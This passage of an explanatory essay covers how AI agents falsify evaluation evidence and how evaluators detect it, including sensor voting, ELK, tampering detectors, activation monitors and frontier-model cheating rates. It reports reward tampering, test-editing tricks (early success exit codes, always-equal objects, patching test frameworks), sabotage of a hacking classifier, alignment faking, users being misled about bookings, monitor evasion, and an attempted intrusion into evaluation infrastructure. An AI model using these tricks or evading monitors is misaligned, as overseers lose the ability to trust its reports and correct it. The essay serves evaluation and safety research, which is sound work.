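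| Two | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 | Fail | Void |
| Three | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | False pass | Void |
| Five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | False pass | False pass |

When two counters are falsified, a true count of zero would require three counters to be wrong. An evaluator who knows that the agent can reach at most two will therefore conclude that there were three duplicates. When three counters are falsified, the same reasoning leads the evaluator to conclude, with equal confidence, that there were none. If the evaluator allows for three false counters, zero and three fit the readings equally well.

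The last column agrees with the result on power grids. With five readings of one quantity, *m* − *n* = 4, so the agent has to control all five counters to avoid a visible inconsistency. One unaltered counter is enough to expose falsification, but recovering the count takes three. A company willing to void runs therefore needs fewer trustworthy counters than one that requires every run to pass or fail.

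Voiding tests also has drawbacks. An agent that was going to fail can void the test by falsifying a single counter, so a company that simply reruns void tests gives it another chance. Harmless glitches also void tests. If each counter independently shows a false duplicate on 1% of days, the five will disagree on about 5% of days after a real repair.

These numbers refer to sensors that the agent would have to falsify separately. Fawzi and colleagues note that a false reading can come from the sensor or from the communication link between the sensor and the receiver. If three of the five counters write to one log, a single edit to that log falsifies all three, and a company that counts the five counters as five votes gets a false pass. If it counts the shared log as one vote, it has three votes and can tolerate one false vote. The extra counters still protect against a counter that breaks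 down by itself. Similarly, asking three AI judges to read the transcript may average out careless reading, but if the agent has altered the transcript, all three receive the same false evidence.

### Random checks by an independent channel

The bank's ledger is better evidence than any number of editable dashboards, but checking every job against it may cost too much. Suppose the company gives an agent many separate repairs and, without warning, independently checks each report against the ledger with probability 10%. If the agent falsifies the evidence for 20 repairs, the probability that all 20 escape the check is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The company therefore has about an 88% chance of checking at least one of them.

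If honest repairs always match the ledger and falsified ones never do, the company can fail the agent on any mismatch. Its false pass rate is then 12% and its false fail rate is 0. The checks raise the total variation distance from 0 to 0.88, even though the agent's other evidence is a perfect imitation. The company's rule does as well as the limit allows.

The probability of catching the agent rises with the number of repairs it falsifies, from 10% for one to 41% for five and 99% for 44. A 10% chance is poor protection if that one repair decides whether the company gives the agent control of all its servers, so the company needs to check every repair that a decision like this depends on.

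Predictable checks are even less useful. If the company always reads the ledger on the first of the month, or if the agent can see someone opening the ledger before it submits its report, the agent can do honest work on those occasions and falsify its other reports. The chance of catching the falsification falls to 0, even though the company checks as often as before.

The arithmetic also assumes that the company selects each repair for checking independently. If it checks whole days at random, and the agent falsifies all 20 repairs on the same day, the chance of catching the agent is 10% again. The auditor also has to recognise a falsification when checking the repair. If the auditor notices only half of the mismatches, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falsifications falls from 88% to 64%.

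Even when everything works, random checks catch falsification late. If 10% of repairs are checked, an average of nine falsified repairs will go through before one is caught. This may be acceptable for an evaluation meant to decide the agent's future, but less so if each falsified repair costs customers money.

### Human judges who see part of the work

A person's rating is also an observation, and it depends on what the person saw. Companies use such ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of attempts and training favours the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what this training produces when people see only part of what the system did.

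In their model, the person forms a belief about what happened from the visible evidence and judges the attempt by its expected value under that belief. *G* is the true value of an attempt and *G*_obs is the value it appears to have. If the observations are deterministic, meaning that each state always produces the same observation, then unlimited feedback trains the system towards the policy with the highest average *G*_obs. The overestimation error is the amount by which *G*_obs exceeds *G*, and the underestimation error is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*_obs. Each error is 0 when there is no excess.

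Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with a reference policy, for which they use the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimation error is higher and the policy appears better.
- Overjustification means that the average underestimation error is lower but the policy is truly worse.

The second definition is less intuitive because the behavior it describes makes the person better informed. Lang and colleagues compare this behavior to that of a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour showing how much work went into last week, the advisor gets a more accurate picture, but the research suffers.

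Their main theorem is that a policy that appears best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the policy that is best. Average apparent value equals average true value plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The policy that appears best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy, so it must have more overestimation error (deceptive inflation), less underestimation error (overjustification) or both.

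In one of their examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with error messages suppressed. A normal installation that fails leaves an error in the log, but a failed installation with suppressed errors leaves no trace, just like skipping CUDA. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator suspects with some probability that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it skipped CUDA. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, training teaches the agent to suppress the errors, which is deceptive inflation. In simulations, the agent switched to normal installation at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

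Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. Lang and colleagues give another example in which a successful installation leaves no log message by default. An evaluator who distrusts empty logs undervalues these successes, and the agent learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would prefer not to read. This is the trade-off between α and β again. If hidden failures and unlogged successes leave the same empty log, judging empty logs more strictly reduces false passes but increases false fails.

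Developers who know exactly how the evaluator forms beliefs can build that knowledge into the training. Lang and colleagues tried this on four tiny, constructed tasks with a simulated evaluator. Standard training failed on all four, while their method found the best policy on three, though their theory suggests that one of those successes was luck. The method can't supply information that the feedback lacks. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two cases' values. Their model also leaves out systems that tell people directly how well they did, as the payment agent does in its report.

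### Asking the system what it knows

All of these remedies look for evidence outside the system, but an agent that edited the dashboard may also contain information about the edit. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such information. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, and called the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

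Christiano, Cotra and Xu give the example of an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some protect the diamond, while others end with a fake on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the room, and the footage looks equally good. But the predictor can't predict what a tampered camera will show unless its calculations somehow include the tampering. They say that in this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering.

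The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it also answers correctly when they can't tell.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as the answer. In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally well. If a thief has swapped the diamond in a way that nobody could see, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If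 the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and scores better than the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it. It may fail against a system that carries out sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

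The sensor results show that the outcome can be recovered when two of five cameras are false, but a plan might falsify more than two. Adding cameras also doesn't turn a human simulator into a direct translator. The simulator would report what a person would believe after watching all the cameras, so it would still be wrong about any swap hidden from all of them.

One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator can give different answers in two situations that look the same on camera, which a simple human simulator can't do. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Its answers vary as much as required without revealing any more of the truth.

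Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the influence diagrams described earlier for reward tampering. They distinguish truthfulness, giving the correct answer, from honesty, giving the answer the agent considers most probable. An agent with limited information can always be honest but can't always be truthful. Sufficiently capable agents with enough information are truthful exactly when they are honest, so rewarding correct answers looks like a promising way to train honesty.

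The difficulty is that developers can reward only what they can check. Friedl and colleagues call an agent an "evaluation simulator" if it gives the answers that the evaluator would accept. They proved two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and an agent could learn their pattern, every fully capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as it has no preference among agents that perform equally well.

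Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, using examples that the engineer has labelled correctly. The model could learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. Both fit the training examples, and they lead to different judgments only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

The title of their paper is stronger than the second result. "May" doesn't specify a probability, and the theorem doesn't cover training that has some reason to prefer honest agents, such as evidence from inside the model. But the result is optimistic in assuming that developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues treat translating between different descriptions as a crucial part of the problem.

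Some researchers would rather avoid the problem than solve it. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio argued for machines that understand the world very well but have no goals of their own, and said he was more convinced than ever that completely trustworthy ones are possible. Friedl and colleagues reply that their results also apply to his proposed "Scientist AI". A system without goals lacks a motive to deceive, but it can still have learned to predict what an evaluator would accept.

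*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on feedback of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is in each case. In use, the model is asked to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. Nobody can supply training examples from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model generalising from its training in the intended way. Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that good behaviour in training can't guarantee this, though it may still happen.

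Experiments show that models sometimes hold retrievable knowledge that they don't volunteer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used models that had learned in training to suppress facts about sensitive topics. Techniques for eliciting honesty consistently recovered more of these facts than ordinary questioning did. None of the techniques used data about the sensitive topics, so the facts must have come from the models themselves. Sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts, were not effective.

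*Split Personality Training* (2026) gave a model a second, "honest" persona that comments on the model's behaviour. The persona detected hidden reward hacks in a test model from Anthropic with 96% accuracy. It often listed specific hacks even when the researchers activated it on an empty conversation, a kind of input its training had not included. The paper concedes that some reliance on shortcuts is unavoidable because another model generated the training data.

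In both experiments, the researchers knew the hidden facts, so they could grade the answers. A company that asks its agent whether the dashboard is accurate, and has no ledger to check it against, can't tell a direct translator's "yes" from a human simulator's. It could estimate the reporter's reliability on faults it planted itself, but the estimate applies to real tampering only if the reporter treats both the same way.

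## Controlled experiments on falsified measurements and misled judges

Researchers can measure how well a detector recognises falsified evidence by building small artificial settings in which they know the truth but hide it from the detector. In 2023, Roger and colleagues did this with four text datasets in which the measurements sometimes falsely indicate success.

### A vault with three checks

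The simplest collection turns the diamond vault of Christiano and colleagues into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with one diamond. A "protector" performs a few actions, then a "robber" performs a few more. Three checks, all of which a diamond satisfies, then test whether the greatest shine in the vault is 5, whether the greatest hardness is 5, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in the printed contents.

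In one program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list and the robber takes the last object, which is the glass. In another, the protector puts a hard rock at the front of the list and replaces two functions that the checks use. The robber again takes the last object, which this time is the diamond. All three checks pass in both programs.

| Check | Diamond still in the vault | Diamond stolen |
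|---|---|---|
| Greatest shine is 5 | The diamond has a shine of 5 | The replaced function always returns 5 |
| Greatest hardness is 5 | The diamond has a hardness of 5 | The rock is as hard as a diamond |
| "Diamond" appears in the contents | The list contains a diamond | The replaced function always returns text that mentions one |

Roger and colleagues call the first program a real positive and the second a fake positive. A detector reads a program's text, without the results of the checks, and should score real positives higher than fake ones.

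They wrote 76 hard kinds of action, which can make every check pass after the diamond is gone, and 29 easy kinds, which never do. The trusted set contains 5,000 programs built only from easy actions, so its measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs built from both kinds. In 40% of them the diamond is there and every check passes, and in 10% the diamond is gone and every check still passes. The rest fail at least one check. Whoever trains the detector knows the check results for all the programs, but not which of the untrusted programs pass every check with the diamond gone.

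The trusted set stands for an AI system's early work, which people still understand well enough to rule out tampering. For the payment company, it might be a few simple repairs that an engineer can follow line by line.

### Stories, edited texts and faulty functions

For the second collection, the language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. An auditor visits the bank's website, telephones the bank and follows up some of the transactions. GPT-4 then judged what each inspection would find and whether the money was really in the account. In the fake positives, the AI plans to deceive the auditor, for instance with a copy of the bank's website. A detector could identify these stories just by noticing criminal vocabulary, so the collection also includes stories in which the AI actually earns the money by hacking or forgery, and stories in which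 outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure.

In the third collection, each item is a piece of text with a list of conditions, and each condition the text meets triggers some edits. The outcome of interest is whether the text meets the last condition, which triggers edits that add positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film. The measurements are whether the edited text contains each of these. Other conditions can trigger similar edits, so all three can appear even when the text doesn't meet the last condition.

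The fourth collection contains programming functions like the one that doubles its first number instead of adding two. Each function has five to ten test cases, and the outcome is that the function is correct. The researchers built the trusted set from functions of up to four lines, leaving out wrong ones that passed some of their tests.

Only the vault and the stories contain falsified observations in the strict sense. When a wrong function passes its tests, the test results are still accurate, and in the edited texts no one has a stake in the result. Even in the vault, the researchers wrote the actions by hand and combined them at random, so no agent chose to tamper.

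### Seven detectors and a ceiling

For most of their detectors, Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. They hoped that the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing the text) would also contain the truth about the diamond, and that a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could extract it.

| Detector | How it is trained | Why it might work |
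|---|---|---|
| Trusted-only model | A fresh model learns from the trusted set whether all checks pass | The truth may be easier to learn than the behaviour of the checks |
| Measurement predictor | A model learns to predict the checks on both sets | It may be less confident when something strange is going on |
| Trusted-only probe | A probe on the finished predictor learns from the trusted set | The predictor may represent the truth in a form that carries over |
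| Evidence-of-tampering probe | A probe learns to tell trusted items from untrusted ones whose checks disagree | Failed tampering may resemble successful tampering inside the model |
| Dirtiness probe | A probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives | Fake positives may be stranger than real ones |
| Probing after concept erasure | The researchers delete the direction in the activations that tracks "all checks pass", then train a probe on the trusted set | The most useful information left may be the truth |
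| Exclusion fine-tuning | The predictor keeps learning individual checks, but its overall prediction never learns from untrusted items that pass them all | The overall prediction may come to depend on the truth alone |

The first two are the simple baselines. The ceiling is a detector trained on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the vault, the evidence-of-tampering probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. So the best detector still preferred the fake in 7% of pairs. (Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how far this is from the ceiling. Their summary table has four techniques coming close to it, while their discussion of the vault results says that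 none does.)

On the stories, the ceiling was nearly perfect. The evidence-of-tampering probe scored best, but well below the ceiling. Some of the simpler methods scored under 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the fakes higher. The same probe was best on the edited texts, again far below the ceiling. On the functions, every advanced technique did worse than the simple baselines.

One likely reason for this pattern is that the best technique learns from examples of partial tampering, which leave some checks disagreeing with others. In the vault, checks rarely disagree unless something has interfered with them. But a function with an ordinary bug also passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between tests is not evidence of tampering. The need for such examples also makes the technique hard to apply to a capable agent, because training pushes an agent away from leaving inconsistent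 evidence. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could supply examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the agent to tamper in a safe environment.

Two further experiments make the score of 0.93 on the vault look less impressive. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models relied more on patterns in the generated data than on an understanding of code. The evidence-of-tampering probe stopped working on a version of the stories that states whether the auditor will notice tampering. Roger and colleagues think the probe had learned to detect whether the overseer would find evidence, as a human simulator would. Training a whole model on the same comparison, instead of a probe, raised some versions back to between 0.90 and 0.95.

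An evaluator also needs a cut-off score to decide which measurements are fake, and an AUROC doesn't provide one. In the vault experiment, the researchers estimated a cut-off without knowing the true answers by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. They warn that real data may be harder, because different kinds of tampering could form several clusters of scores.

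### Looking for anything unusual inside the model

A detector doesn't need a description of tampering if it can identify when a model reached its answer in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center set out this idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, hoping that a model's calculations differ between real and faked success even when it predicts the same footage for both.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea with a design similar to that of Roger and colleagues. They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". They trained detectors on the models' internals from easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob questions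 from a mix of hard Alice and Bob questions.

No detector worked across all the models and tasks. The best one averaged 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. It had access to the unlabelled test questions beforehand, which suits a developer who wants to reduce a recurring problem over time. Detectors given only trusted examples did modestly worse, but their results are the relevant ones for catching something dangerous the first time. On Llama, average scores outside arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

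An earlier version of these datasets used two names, so a detector could do well by noticing that the prompt didn't say "Alice". Johnston and colleagues spread the behaviour over 32 names and tested the detector on names not used in its training. Scores then fell on most tasks, often by a lot. The experimenters' choice of names had given away the answer, which is an easy mistake to make when the same people plant the anomaly and build the test for it.

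Tasks that were easy for one detector tended to be easy for the others, and two of the scoring methods had a correlation of 0.97. A company that runs five such detectors therefore gets far less evidence than five independent detectors would provide.

### Tampering that arises from training

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when a measurement would be false. Two studies at Anthropic instead let a model discover on its own how to falsify measurements.

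In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on a series of tasks that it could game. Early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one let it alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward. It tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those 45 it also edited the tests that would have exposed the change. A version of the assistant not trained on the series never tampered with the reward in 100,000 attempts.

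The counts are small, and they come from an old model and from tasks that the researchers had made easy to game. The interesting result is that practice at flattery and doctoring checklists made the assistant more likely to edit its reward code, even though it had never been rewarded for doing so. Retraining it not to game the early tasks lowered the rate of these edits, but not to zero.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Three tricks could make broken code pass the tests. The model could end the test program early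 with an exit code that signals success, return an object that tests as equal to whatever it is compared with, or patch the testing software to report every test as passed.

As the model learned these tricks, it also started to behave badly in unrelated situations. When the researchers asked it to help write a classifier to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs, and the resulting classifiers were 65% as effective as those from a baseline model. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, in 50% of responses its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to be aligned. Standard safety training based on human feedback made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned in some agentic ones.

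The sabotage result matters for anyone writing a success criterion because the target was a detector. If the payment company lets the agent that repaired the server also write the program that checks for duplicates, the agent can sabotage its own scorer, and a sabotaged scorer may look like ordinary mediocre code.

One of Anthropic's remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. This helps developers, but it doesn't help evaluators who rely on the tests the model cheats on, because the model still produces just as many false passes.

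Neither study shows how often tampering arises when developers aren't looking for it, because the researchers chose tasks with known holes and, in the second study, described them to the model.

### When the instrument is a person

When the check is a person's judgement, a model can learn to produce false passes without tampering with any files. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long reading passages and solve programming problems. They then gave recruited evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer, and compared the judgements with the correct answers.

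Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model got better at inventing or selecting evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. On the programming problems, it wrote partly wrong programs that passed the tests people had thought of, and its code was harder to read.

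This is the "deceptive inflation" of Lang and colleagues, observed with human evaluators instead of a simulated one. It arose from errors in human judgement during a fairly normal training process, without anyone asking for it. The time limit probably matters, and I expect a specialist with a whole day would accept fewer bad programs, but few companies give each piece of an agent's work that much attention.

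In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an assistant to get good ratings from users played by language models. In a booking task, the assistant learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the system had returned an error, because users gave their ratings before they could find out.

When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the assistant also learned to pick them out and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Adding safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but backfired in others by making the manipulation subtler. These results depend on simulated users reacting roughly as people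 would, a bigger assumption than any in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Human reviewers can miss sabotage even when no model has been trained to evade them. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* tested whether auditors could find sabotage that researchers had planted in machine-learning code. Human auditors given two hours scored an AUROC of 0.68. The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.77 with access to full experiments. Given five attempts at a fix, the humans succeeded 54% of the time and Gemini 53%. The human auditors also said they relied heavily on language models to understand the code, so a company that adds a human reviewer to an AI reviewer may be counting much of the same judgement twice.

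### Activations as an extra channel

If reports, tests and human ratings can all mislead, an obvious next step is to examine the model's activations. This has become more necessary because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

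Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside its models. It has moved towards work that can help with safety within six to 18 months, including monitors that read activations and investigations into why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A newer tool translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards closer reconstructions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested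 but didn't say so.

That training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A fluent description could be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Such a monitor may be only a partly independent channel. The payment agent can't edit its own activations with the tools it has, and the company can store the readings where the agent can't reach them. But training changes activations, and if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor fires, the model may learn to think in ways that the monitor misses. The apple-collecting agent of Uesato and colleagues got past its detector in this way, though that detector watched behaviour, not activations.

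In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), researchers used monitors of a model's activations to adjust its rewards during training, and reward hacking stayed low in all three repetitions. They then ran 553 labelled responses through the trained models. The unchanged monitors still flagged nearly all the hacking responses and raised few false alarms, so training hadn't hidden the familiar hacks from them. But because the researchers supplied those responses, the result could have been the same for a model that had discovered a new hack that the monitors couldn't detect.

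Lie detectors that read activations have a more basic limit, because activations carry information about what the model has computed, which may differ from what happened. In the rigged database experiment of *Incident-Arena*, agents reported a fault as resolved after a test write happened to succeed. If an agent really represents the repair as successful, there is no lie to detect. A clean reading therefore can't justify a pass by itself, though a suspicious one is a good reason to void the run or check the bank's ledger.

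### From planted tampering to the real thing

Most of the detection rates above come from experiments in which the researchers knew the answer because they had planted what they were trying to detect. To test how well such results carry over, Wen and colleagues took a probing method that had worked on models with deliberately planted deceptive behaviour and applied it to their own models, which had become misleading as a side effect of training. The method didn't generalise. Johnston and colleagues similarly found that a probe inspired by earlier work on planted "sleeper agents" was much less accurate on their quirky models.

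Even tests on unfamiliar models often stay close to the training material. The monitor in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) learns from two models, one fine-tuned entirely on examples of reward hacking and one harmless control. It is tested on new models whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples, but those examples come from the same collection. A high score would not show how well the monitor handles tricks outside that collection.

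In 2023, Roger and colleagues noted that their datasets are fixed, so nothing in them adapts to the detector, and recommended training agents that have an incentive to avoid being caught. Such an agent would keep whichever forms of tampering the detector ranks as real. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on randomly assembled thefts could therefore do very badly against a thief that can choose the kinds of theft it ranks wrongly.

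Researchers can instead collect misbehaviour that nobody planted, but then they can't be certain which runs contain it. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes both planted and unplanted misbehaviour. It contains 2,690 agent runs that people reviewed and another 8,229 that METR believes are harmless, though it estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. On the reviewed runs, the best monitors, language models instructed to look for misbehaviour, reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 on two detection tasks.

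Those scores are better than most of the probes achieved, and on more realistic material, but they measure agreement with human reviewers. If an agent hid what it did well enough to fool the reviewer, the run was labeled harmless, and a monitor that caught the agent would be counted as giving a false positive.

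## Scoring frontier models that cheat

Labelling a run as cheating requires a definition of cheating. Three organisations that test frontier models, the most capable models of their time, have published definitions that classify some ordinary cases differently.

Hamin and Edelman defined cheating in late 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. Under their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating by the model's conduct, as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. METR counts a model as cheating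 when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows.

Suppose the payment agent edits the test files, but the company restores the originals before scoring. AISI would count this as an attempt to cheat. On a literal reading of the other two definitions it isn't cheating, because the edit neither solved the task nor raised the score. (CAISI does report such runs, but separately, as unsuccessful cheating.)

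Now suppose the agent finds a finished patch that an engineer left on the server, and installs it. Even if no rule forbade this, CAISI would call it cheating if the company wanted to measure whether the agent can write a patch itself. Under the other two definitions, whether it counts as cheating depends on how the company described the task.

In the opening *Background* section of its NIST write-up, CAISI argues that a run's validity depends on whether it violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. One model may believe that it's allowed to search the web for the answer to a hacking puzzle, while another knows that it isn't. If both submit the same copied answer, neither score predicts how the model would do against a system with no published solution. Such scores also make comparisons unfair, since they penalise models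 that keep to the spirit of the instructions. CAISI considers a model's willingness to violate that spirit important, but treats it as a separate question.

This is convincing for measurements of ability, but the evaluator has to write the intent down before the runs start. Otherwise, it could decide afterwards that an unwelcome success was a cheat. If the company wants to know whether it can trust the agent with its passwords, the evaluation should measure rule-breaking itself. AISI's definition then fits better, because a failed attempt to break in is nearly as informative as a successful one.

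### How often models cheat

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI searched its own old evaluation logs for cheating. Three language models read each transcript along with a list of known cheats for that benchmark, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average rating was at least 5. People then checked every successful cheat.

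| Benchmark | Task | How models cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a hacking puzzle | Looked up the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
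| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Attack a server through a specified flaw | Crashed the server in some other way | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds, and they average over several models. CAISI found five bug fixes that passed the tests but would clearly not have worked in the real software, all from OpenAI's o4-mini. That model attempted 498 tasks, so its own rate was 1%.

The CVE-Bench rate depends as much on the tasks as on the models. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would send the server into an infinite loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer recorded a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding. Several models found loopholes in the same few of the 15 tasks.

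Reporting cheating as a share of all runs can also make the problem look smaller than it is to anyone who relies on the successes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed in 41.5% of runs but passed without cheating in only 26.1%, so 37.1% of the passes were false. Kouremetis contrasts this with CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench, but CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failed ones. Measured the same way, Kouremetis's figure is 15.4%, about 50 times as high as CAISI's.

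AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Its cybersecurity tasks ask a model to find a hidden string in a simulated environment, and each task limits what the model may attack. AISI ran five models 475 times each. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the share of runs with an attempt as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so these rates don't reliably rank the three OpenAI models.

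A language model monitored the runs for cheating by reading each model's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated its miss rate by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. The write-up doesn't give that rate, and it calls the results lower-bound estimates. This test can't show how well the monitor detects cheating that people would miss. The human labels in METR's MALT dataset have the same limitation.

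Asking the models about cheating was not a reliable way to identify it. They didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said it was allowed, and they may have really misunderstood. A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had described models that disavowed cheating strategies when asked. The models' written reasoning was also inconclusive. Models often cheated without any reasoning about it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

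*ImpossibleBench* (2025) detects cheating without a monitor. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered common programming benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. No honest solution can pass, so any model that passes must have cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, according to NIST, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no such trend across its five models and suspects that training methods matter more than raw ability. The two results are compatible, because a capable model cannot use its ability to pass an impossible task honestly. But the cheating rate on impossible tasks is weak evidence of how often a model cheats when it could succeed honestly.

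AISI once created an impossible task through a configuration error. The model persisted, eventually running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

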